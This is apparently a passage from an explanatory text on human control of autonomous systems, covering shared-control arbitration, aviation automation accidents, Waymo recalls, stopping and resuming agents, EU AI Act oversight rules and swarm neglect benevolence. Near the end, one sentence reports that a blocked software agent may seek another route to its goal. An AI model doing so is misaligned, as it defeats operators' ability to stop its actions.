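An operator can also add information to a map before any machine requests it, for instance by marking a region as a priority. To see how this can work in the CSIRO team's auction, suppose that marking a region doubles the reward for every task inside it. As before, each task starts at 10 points and loses a tenth of its remaining value each minute.

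An idle robot can choose between a task three minutes away, outside the marked region, and another eight minutes away, inside it. The near task is worth 7.3 points. The far one would be worth 4.3, but the mark doubles that to 8.6, so the robot chooses the far task. If the far task were ten minutes away, it would be worth only 7.0 even when doubled, and the robot would choose the near one. Doubling the reward makes up for about six and a half minutes of extra travel.

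The main advantage of marking a region is that the operator doesn't have to know which robots are free, but this also means the result can surprise them. If the region contains several tasks, the mark draws in every robot for which the trip is now worthwhile, and other parts of the tunnel may go unsearched. The effect does end by itself once the robots have finished the tasks in the region.

A no-go zone has no such natural end. It adds a penalty to every path that crosses the area. If the direct tunnel is 60 metres long and the detour is 90, any penalty equivalent to more than 30 metres of travel makes the robot take the detour. The size of the penalty matters most when there is no detour. If the robot's only way home crosses the zone, it will still return if the penalty is finite, but it will be stranded if the ban is absolute.

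Waymo used restrictions like these when its cars had trouble with floods. On faster roads, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it updated the cars' maps and tightened the limits on the weather they could drive in, and all affected vehicles had the changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News recounts in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A map can show places that tend to flood, but it helps less when water collects somewhere new.

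### Leaders, beacons and settings in a swarm

In a *swarm*, many robots follow local rules and no central controller assigns their work. The operator may have no practical way to direct each robot individually, but can control a few robots that the others follow, place a beacon that nearby robots react to, or change a setting in the rules.

Suppose ten robots are travelling north, at 0 degrees, and at each step every robot turns to the average heading of the whole group. The operator turns one of them east, to 90 degrees. If that robot then goes back to following the rule, the whole group settles at 9 degrees, because the other nine headings of 0 pull the average down. If the operator holds it at 90 degrees, it becomes a *leader*. The others close a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so they reach 9 degrees, then about 17, and after 22 steps about 81.

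With a hundred robots and one leader, the others close only a hundredth of the remaining gap between their direction and the leader's at each step, and need about 69 steps to get halfway. The operator therefore also has to work out when to send the next command. Two leaders can also work against each other. In a group of ten, if one operator holds a robot at 90 degrees and another holds one at 0, the other eight settle at 45 degrees, a direction that neither operator chose.

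A beacon influences robots according to where they are, so the operator need not know which ones will pass. It might attract robots within 20 metres or repel them. Robots beyond its range are affected only if their neighbours' movements pass on its influence.

Changing a setting affects every robot that receives the message, and a small change can have a large effect. Robots with a radio range of 50 metres might keep 30 metres apart. If an operator raised the spacing to 60 metres to cover more ground, the robots would lose contact with one another as they spread out. The command to close up again might then reach only those still near the transmitter.

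### Signals from police

People outside the operating company also need to direct autonomous vehicles. A police officer's raised hand is legally an order, but a driverless car's software has to recognize the gesture in camera images, determine whom it is for and keep it in memory.

On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer and then lost its view of the officer, as The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds details from the recall filing. On 8 May the car stopped at an officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and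 collided with another vehicle.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo submitted to the regulator. It appears to describe the same event, though the exact day is hidden in the published version. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin while the Waymo car was travelling at 8 miles an hour, and the other car had entered the junction because an officer directed it to. Nobody reported an injury.

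The empty junction was good evidence that the way was clear, but not that the car had permission to go, which it also needed. Software that combines clearance and permission into a single judgement of whether it is safe to proceed can make a car disobey an officer's order because the way is clear. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

On the same day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a *traffic break*. During a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

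Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that California Highway Patrol officers had to put their vehicles in the driverless car's way, after which it stayed behind them. The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. The car apparently treated the weaving patrol cars as slow traffic to get round. Blocking its path worked without requiring it to interpret what a patrol car means.

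On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone the day before, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It added that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in every market.

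In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo had given two causes for the earlier incidents. A car might fail to recognize a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better signs or a message from the road crew could help a car recognize the zone, but they would do little for one that recognizes it and drives in anyway because it gives too much weight to another hazard.

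Cars also have to decide whose signals to follow. Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Suppose strangers wave a car on in 60% of the cases where the way is clear and in 40% of those where it is blocked. A stranger's wave would raise the certainty of the car in the constructed example that the way is clear from 80% to only 86%, and it would keep waiting. A car should need less evidence to obey a signal to stop, because obeying a false one usually causes only a delay, while obeying a false signal to go can cause a crash. Stopping can still do serious harm, though, since a car that stops for anyone can block an ambulance.

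### How long a fact stays true

The car in Austin dropped the officer's order too early. A robot that goes on using a gap after the roof has shifted has kept its information for too long. If changes come at random, at a steady average rate, the chance that nothing has changed after a time t is

e^(−t/T)

where T is the average time between changes and e is about 2.718. If an officer changes the signal every 30 seconds on average, an order is about 90% likely to stand unchanged three seconds after the officer disappears from view. If a rubble heap shifts once in ten hours on average, a mark beside it is about 90% likely to be right after a full hour. A single time limit for all information would be far too long for the officer or far too short for the rubble.

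The car also can't treat a long wait as permission to go. An officer alternates between "stop" and "go", so as time passes without a new signal, the chance that the car is allowed to go rises towards 50% but not above it. The car should stay put until it sees the officer again or someone else tells it what the officer wants.

Sharing a report across a fleet makes it more useful, but also increases the harm if it is wrong. If one car's report of a closed lane goes onto the fleet's common map, hundreds of cars can avoid the lane, but they will keep avoiding it after it reopens unless something removes the mark. Machines that use the map may have no record of who made the mark or why. Storing a time, a source and an expiry condition with each mark would let the software discount old reports and help an operator correct a mark.

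The sender may also report a fact correctly but misjudge how the machine will respond to it. An operator who correctly marks a tunnel as blocked may expect the robot to turn back, but the planner may choose a longer tunnel that takes it out of radio range. The operator could see this in a preview of the new route before confirming the mark. The preview would not show routes that the robot, or another robot with the same map, plans later.

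## Overriding, stopping and handing back control

When an operator marks a tunnel as blocked, the planner still chooses the new route. With a joystick, the operator gives steering commands directly, but the software may be producing its own at the same moment. The arbitration rule determines which command reaches the wheels, or how much of each.

### Three arbitration rules

Under the simplest rule, the software's commands have no effect while the operator is steering, so it is at least clear who is in control. But the result is only as good as the operator's judgement. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly concludes that the car is heading for a crash and jerks the wheel. Under this rule the car swerves, even though it had been driving safely.

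A second rule lets the machine limit what the human may do. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes a version that replaces the human's command only if that command would lead to an unsafe state. This would protect the startled driver, but Trautman also gives an example where such a safeguard backfires. A robot is in a hallway where people are waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear and steers straight ahead. The robot's sensors detect only people in the way, so the safeguard overrides the operator's command and sends the robot towards the wall, where it gets caught among the people walking into the lift.

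The third rule blends the two commands:

u = a × human command + (1 − a) × machine command

Here u is the command the robot carries out, and a is the human's share of control, between 0 and 1. The human has full control when a is 1, and the machine does when a is 0. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats switching control as a special case of blending. It also points out that some commands cannot be averaged. For example, a device that accepts only single steps in fixed directions cannot combine the human's "up" with the software's "right" into a step between the two.

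### When two safe commands make a crash

Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 20 degrees right, and either would clear it. Counting left as negative, equal shares give

0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

Unequal shares often fail too. If the robot must turn at least 15 degrees to get past, the human's share must be at least 0.875 to pass on the left or at most 0.125 to pass on the right. All the shares between those values, three quarters of the range, cause a collision.

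Trautman argues that averaging fails because it assumes each side has only one plan. The software usually has a second route that is almost as good, and the operator's input is evidence about which one to take. His alternative picks the most probable combination of what the operator and the robot will do. In a simplified version, the software might rate the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left at 0.4, while the operator's steering makes it 90% likely they want to go left. Going left together then scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and going right together scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the robot makes the full turn to the left.

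Trautman supports this with theorems and imagined scenarios. The theorems show that his method is optimal given a model of what the operator is likely to do, but not how good such models are in practice.

### Weighting by confidence in the human's goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, kept the blend of human and robot control but let the shares change. The robot predicts what the person is trying to reach, and its share of control depends on the confidence of that prediction. If it cannot predict the goal, the person should do most of the steering.

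One of their ways to predict the goal compares the person's path so far with the most direct path to each object. Suppose someone is guiding a robot arm on a table with a cup and a bottle, and the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the extra distance the path implies:

| | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled so far | 4 | 4 |
| Shortest distance from here | 3 | 5.5 |
| Shortest distance from the start | 5 | 9 |
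| Extra distance | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 4 + 5.5 − 9 = 0.5 |
| Probability | 18% | 82% |

The bottle is the better guess, even though the cup is closer, because a person who wanted the cup would have made a much larger detour. When Dragan and Srinivasa applied a simple version of this method to recorded arm movements, it identified the right object for a larger share of the time than a method that always guessed the nearest object.

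They also asked eight students to pick up objects with a robot arm under two forms of assistance. In the timid form, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never became total. In the aggressive form, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the robot's prediction wrong in half the tasks, and across all tasks the aggressive form took 19.4 seconds longer on average. They estimated that it would be faster overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. That estimate is uncertain with only eight participants, but the aggressive form saved time on hard tasks when the prediction was right.

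Some students preferred the timid form on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realizing that they had lost control. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) found a similar split in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, where the robot acted on all the goals the person might have without first settling on one. People finished faster and with less input than under a standard blend, but they disagreed about which system was better because the faster one left them with less control.

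Confidence can also mislead when the person wants something that is not on the robot's list. If the extra distances in the table were 6 for the cup and 4.5 for the bottle, the bottle would still come out at 82%, because the calculation only compares the two. Neither goal would explain the path well, and the person may be reaching for a spoon. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) deals with this by measuring how well the most likely goal explains the input and shifting control back to the person when the fit is poor.

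Another safeguard is to limit the robot's share. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8, so the person always has some influence. But a cap alone doesn't guarantee that the person can override the robot. In the pillar example, a human share of 0.2 would still send the robot 12 degrees to the right while the operator steered 20 degrees left.

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the person more control the harder they push. If the person's and the software's commands point the same way and the software is fully confident, the formula sets the software's target share of control at 91% for a push at a fifth of full strength, 25% for a half-strength push, and almost nothing for a full push. If the commands point in opposite directions, the target share is close to zero however gently the person pushes. The software's actual share moves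 halfway towards the target at each step, which gives the person time to adjust.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airliners have long used the first two rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two main manufacturers. Airbus gives its flight controls *hard limits*, which stop a pilot from making a change that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing traditionally uses *soft limits*, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them, even if this takes the aircraft outside the range of speeds and movements it was built for.

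A hard limit may block the right action if a sensor is wrong or the designers did not foresee the situation. A soft limit gives no protection from a pilot who confidently does the wrong thing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach works well when the manufacturer applies it consistently in design, training and operation. The aircraft's safety records offer little reason to prefer one, and pilots seem to run into trouble when an aircraft does not follow the rule they know.

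### The 737 MAX: an override that was hard to perform

Boeing's 737 MAX departed from that rule. Its new engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Less than five months later, MCAS also activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which then crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

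The Lion Air pilots had three ways to counter MCAS, which KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes in detail:

- They could pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s this interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active.
- They could press the electric trim switches to tilt the stabilizer back. This worked, but it also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.
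- They could use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and then turn a wheel by hand. This stopped MCAS for good.

The second option could make things worse because a short press reset MCAS without undoing all of its last movement, so the next activation started from a lower nose position. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel.

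Pilots knew the cutout switches from a procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer, one that moves continuously without a command. MCAS stopped and started, so it didn't look like a runaway, and neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They did find the switches, after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, and landed safely.

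Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. When MCAS first activated on flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but doing so no longer stopped the automation. US regulations require that an average pilot can initially counteract such a failure by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. KNKT found that the two flights needed different skills from those Boeing had expected. The pilots had the authority to override MCAS throughout, but to use it they had to know which switch to press.

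### Überlingen: contradictory instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same height on crossing courses over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend. The two TCAS units coordinate, so if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent. An air traffic controller was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and noticed the danger late. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what followed:

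| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Controller: descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend |
| 29 | Controller again: descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS: climb faster | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing crew also descended, as their own TCAS advised. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

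The controller didn't know about the TCAS advice, because TCAS had no link to his screen and he missed the Boeing crew's radio message. The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction had not come first, but they had already begun to descend when the TCAS advice arrived.

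Both aircraft descended because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller. They would have separated if both crews had followed the same source. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended, and under the controller, who gave the Boeing no instruction, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Pilots therefore need a shared rule for conflicting instructions, and BFU recommended that they follow TCAS unless doing so would be too dangerous. TCAS is the better choice because the other aircraft receives matching advice at the same moment, whereas the controller may have spoken to only one crew.

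People may not follow a rule even when it is clear. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes a near miss in which TCAS advised the crew of a small jet to climb and a controller cleared them to descend. They descended, against company procedures, and passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an Airbus. Both pilots were experienced managers at their airline, and the investigators could not explain the decision.

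### Why stopping isn't neutral

An operator who can't tell what is wrong may stop the machine as a precaution, but stopping has side effects like any other intervention. A robot that halts in a narrow tunnel blocks the robots behind it. If it halts out of radio range, it can't receive the command to start again. A drone falls if someone cuts its power, and a legged robot may collapse.

Cutting a machine's power can stop it even if its software has failed, but gives no control over where and how it comes to rest. A controlled stop lets the machine brake, put down a load or land first, but requires working software. A machine may need both, and the operator has to know which one the emergency stop button triggers.

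J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable stopped state that an automated road vehicle should reach when it can't continue. As well as stopping, the vehicle has to reduce the chance of a crash, including one that it might cause while stopped.

Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane just after a bend, where drivers behind can see it from 60 metres away. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour and about 80 metres from 55. That driver can barely stop in time at 45, but would hit the car at 55. If the car can still steer, it should leave the lane before it stops. It should then secure itself, turn on its warning lights, report its location and give someone a way to move it.

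In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that SAE's J3016 should set a minimum standard that a stopped state must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. His example is a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance when a human driver would not. He thinks such a car arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale, where the system may still depend on a person to take over. At level 4, where companies place their driverless taxis, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

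A minimum standard could be too strict for a car whose steering has failed, since its own lane may be the only place it can stop. Smith's comparison with a human driver largely resolves this problem, because a person in a broken-down car would have to stop there too. A working car that stops in its lane because of uncertainty is harder to excuse.

Smith speculates that the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets during the 2025 blackout may have rejected every suggestion from remote staff, though Waymo blamed a backlog of requests. If a car can reject suggestions, its designers should also consider what happens when it rejects all of them. Someone then needs another way to move the car, such as remote driving or a crew on the spot.

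### Handback

Returning control to a machine can be harder than taking control from it. Many controllers add up errors over time, which helps them correct a steady disturbance such as a sloping floor. If the controller keeps adding up errors while a human steers, the stored total can make the machine jump when it takes over again.

Suppose the software is supposed to keep a robot on a line down the middle of a tunnel. The operator takes over and drives parallel to the line, 2 units to one side, to avoid a strip of mud. The software registers an error of 2 for 30 seconds and adds it up at a gain of 0.1:

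0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6 units of steering

At handback, the controller suddenly adds these 6 units to its normal correction. They remain when the robot reaches the line, and only an error in the other direction can cancel them, so the robot overshoots. Engineers call this *integral windup*.

The simplest cure is to freeze the total while a human is steering. The fuller cure, *bumpless transfer*, keeps adjusting the total so that the controller's output matches what the operator is doing. Suppose the controller's normal correction is half the current error, or 1 unit, and the operator is steering straight ahead, at 0. The software sets the stored total to −1, and at handback the output is

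1 + (−1) = 0

which is what the operator was doing, so nothing jumps. The total then grows by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units a second at first, and the robot eases back towards the line. This works well if the operator was driving steadily. If the operator lets go in the middle of a swerve, a perfectly smooth transfer continues the swerve, so the software should wait for steady motion or check that the path ahead is clear.

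Blending can also make transitions between human and robot control smoother. Smith and colleagues found that transitions were 57% smoother with their method than with outright switching, measured by how much the command jumped at the start and end of each intervention. Both methods smoothed the start of interventions, so that smoothing alone doesn't explain the difference. However, a gradual transition may make it harder to tell who is in control.

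Even after a smooth transfer, the robot may resume its old plan and drive back into the mud, because the operator's steering didn't update its map. The planner should therefore start again from the robot's current position, and the operator should be able to record the reason for the override, for example by marking the mud on the map. After a failure, the robot may also need to wait for permission to restart. Mavridou and colleagues give a person who authorizes restarts as one example of human control.

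Lion Air flight 610 shows what can happen when the person taking over doesn't know what the last one was correcting. The captain had been holding the aircraft's height by repeatedly pressing the trim switches, but he passed control to the first officer without mentioning this. Seconds later, MCAS ran for eight seconds and lowered the trim setting from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and later activations lowered it further. He eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft still descended. KNKT noted that the airline's handover procedure did not require the captain to describe how the aircraft was handling.

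Anyone who takes over a machine needs to know its position and speed, and what the current controller is doing to keep it steady. A person who has been watching passively may have lost track of the situation before taking over.

### Software agents stopped halfway

Stopping a software agent usually creates no physical hazard, but it may leave the agent's work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the operator stops it after 600, the records will be split between two databases, and any program that reads only one of them will miss some customers.

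Resuming is easy if the agent has kept a reliable log, except for the record it was working on when it stopped. If the agent writes "done" before each action, a stop in between makes it skip that action later, and if it writes "done" afterwards, it may repeat the action. Repeating a copy may do no harm, but repeating a payment does. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique number so that the receiving system can recognize and ignore a repeat. Before continuing, the agent should also check for changes made during the pause, such as a customer's update to a record.

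The operator may also want to undo the work. The agent can copy records back, but it can't unsend an email. Because some actions can't be undone, it helps to have two kinds of stop, as with physical machines. A controlled stop lets the agent finish the current record, which leaves the data in a consistent state. An immediate stop is better if the agent is deleting the wrong records, even though it leaves more to clean up. Either kind must also stop any programs the agent has started, since these may keep running after the agent has stopped.

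Tests suggest that language models can cope badly with interruptions. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. When new information arrived late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. Some models that had to answer early abandoned their reasoning and gave wrong answers, while others carried on reasoning inside the answer. These were self-contained problems, so the tests don't show how well agents resume after they have changed files or sent messages. The robot arms that Zhang and colleagues tested could reverse their movements before starting a new task, but many actions by software agents can't be reversed.

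Blocking one action doesn't necessarily stop the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an agent may respond to a block by looking for another route to its goal.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

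Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as lifts. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate EU safety laws. However, the EU must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

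The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent that has moved 600 of 1,000 records, a safe state could mean finishing the current record and stopping, or putting all 600 back. The provider has to choose between these before anyone presses the stop button, and the operator needs to know which one the provider chose.

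## When to intervene and when to wait

The operator in the tunnel could also wait, in case the robot gets past the rubble by itself. Most robots do worse the longer nobody attends to them, but a swarm sometimes does better if its operator delays the next command.

### Neglect tolerance

*Neglect tolerance* is how long a system can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Suppose a robot with fresh instructions searches a tunnel at 10 square metres a minute, and the rate drops by 1 for every minute the operator ignores the robot, because it revisits old ground. If the lowest rate the operator can accept is 7, the neglect tolerance is three minutes. In a more cluttered tunnel, where the rate drops twice as fast, it is a minute and a half.

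*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) pairs neglect tolerance with *interaction efficiency*, which describes how performance recovers once the operator returns. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment in which Goodrich and colleagues tested the expectation that more autonomy makes a robot easier to neglect. They gave a robot four control systems with different amounts of autonomy, and the more autonomous versions lost less performance when the operator neglected them.

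Neglect tolerance helps determine how many robots one person can look after, a number called *fan-out*. The usual assumption is that a robot's performance can only decline while it is neglected. If so, earlier attention is always better for the robot, and the only reason to make it wait is that another robot needs help more.

### Neglect benevolence

This assumption can fail for swarms because their robots need time to agree with one another. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term *neglect benevolence* for cases where a system does better if the operator waits before giving the next command.

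Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, who worked on both papers, sets it out. It starts from the rules by which the system moves, one human input, the goal and a measure of performance, such as the time to reach the goal. A state is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state makes performance worse than holding it back. With arrival time as the measure, this means that for some wait w greater than zero,

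arrival time after waiting w < arrival time without waiting

where both times count from the moment the goal changes. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. The 2014 team proved that all stable linear time-invariant systems do. These are systems that settle down by themselves and follow fixed rules in which the rate of change is proportional to quantities such as the distance from the goal.

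A small constructed example shows how waiting can save time. Two coordinates describe the state of a swarm, and each closes its gap to the goal at its own rate:

gap after t seconds = starting gap × e^(−rate × t)

The first coordinate is slow, with a rate of 0.1 per second, and the second is fast, with a rate of 1 per second. The swarm is at (10, 0) and heading for (0, 0) when the operator learns that the swarm must go to (2, 5) instead. It has arrived when both coordinates are within 0.1 of the new goal.

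| Wait before switching | Slow coordinate at the switch | Total time to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 44 seconds |
| 5 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 38 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 23 |
| 16.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 39 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 50 |

If the operator switches at once, the slow coordinate has to travel from 10 to 2, and it slows down as it gets close. At 2.5 it is moving at only 0.05 units a second. If it is still heading for 0 when it passes 2.5, it moves five times as fast, because it has five times as far to go. The old goal therefore brings the slow coordinate to 2 sooner than the new one does. The fast coordinate needs only about four seconds for its whole journey, so it can safely go last. (The very best moment is slightly earlier, at about 15.4 seconds, because the swarm only has to come within 0.1.)

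The gain depends on timing. Waiting ten seconds saves only six seconds, and an operator who switches four seconds after the slow coordinate passes 2 loses most of the benefit, because the coordinate has overshot and must move slowly back. After about 22 seconds, the swarm would have done better with an immediate switch.

Waiting also helps only if the old goal takes the swarm somewhere useful. If the new goal is (10, 5), the slow coordinate is already in the right place and an immediate switch takes four seconds. Waiting even one second lets it drift away, and the journey then takes about 24 seconds. Waiting is also almost useless if both coordinates are slow. With the original goal of (2, 5) and a rate of 0.1 for each, the best wait saves about one second, because the second coordinate now needs 39 seconds and can't be left until last.

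The benefit in this example also depends on the operator being limited to one command. With two, the operator could send the swarm to (0, 5) immediately and then to (2, 5) as the slow coordinate passes 2. The swarm would arrive after about 16 seconds, sooner than with any single command. Waiting is therefore most useful when an operator must choose from a fixed set of formations or behaviours and can't aim past the target.

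The mathematical result applies broadly, but it gives little indication of how often an operator should wait. Even a single coordinate moving from 10 to 0 exhibits neglect benevolence if the new goal is 2. A system can satisfy the definition even if commanding it immediately works better than waiting in most situations its operator meets.

The size of the effect can matter in practice, though. If the swarm in the example has to arrive within 30 seconds, an immediate command fails, and only a switch between about 14 and 18 seconds succeeds. Sycara describes simulated swarms that could also meet some deadlines only if the operator delayed the input. In one simulation of robots changing formation, the best time for the input was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them did when the operator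 delayed the command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), a student project with the same group, demonstrated the principle on small wheeled robots but didn't give arrival times.

### When a slow link makes people wait

Walker and colleagues looked for neglect benevolence in people's behaviour. They asked 21 participants to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

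Participants mostly steered by broadcasting a heading. Each robot misread the heading by a different random amount, then every two seconds turned to the average of its own heading and its neighbours' headings. Averaging cancels much of the error if the group is large. If the robots are typically 60 degrees off, for example, the average of 36 robots is off by about 10 degrees (60 ÷ √36), but the average of a fragment of four is off by about 30. Each new command brings new errors, so a participant who sends commands in quick succession never gives the robots time to average them out.

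Every participant worked under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the display was 10 seconds old, so participants saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delay but added a *predictive display*, which drew a pale shadow where each robot would be when a new command took effect on screen. Connectivity in the table measures how strongly the swarm holds together, and is zero if the swarm has split.

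| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With the delay, people gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence, since the delay made people wait and gave the robots time to settle. But the participants also found about three fewer targets. People who steer using outdated information will often send the swarm to the wrong place, where staying well connected doesn't help. The experiment therefore supports the claim that waiting improves cohesion, but not that it improves the search.

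Later accounts can make the result sound stronger than it was. On average, participants found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands, but Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, described the experiment as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust.

Participants could also order the robots to close gaps and spread out from near neighbours. Some gave this order early and often, which covered more ground but made the swarm's heading less accurate. Others waited until the robots had converged on a heading. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so no single amount of waiting was correct, even within one task.

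Delay doesn't always make people more patient. *Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017) describes an operator who could steer only some robots directly, while the others followed. When messages between the robots were slow, the followers lagged and the operator kept making adjustments. In Walker's experiment, nothing on the screen responded for 20 seconds, so it may have been obvious that there was no point in trying again yet. In the robot study, some robots had responded and others hadn't, which looks more like a mistake that needs correcting.

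### Predictive displays

The predictive display recovered about two thirds of the targets lost to the delay, and the swarm stayed as well connected as it was under delay alone. This is the experiment's most useful result, because it suggests that people can give few commands and still aim them well. The number of targets didn't differ significantly from the condition without delay, but with 21 participants this is weak evidence that the display fully made up for the delay.

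The robots moved at half a metre a second, so the software drew each shadow 10 metres straight ahead of the robot to predict its position in 20 seconds. If the participant had sent a command three seconds earlier, the software predicted only 17 seconds ahead, because the command would change the robot's course after that.

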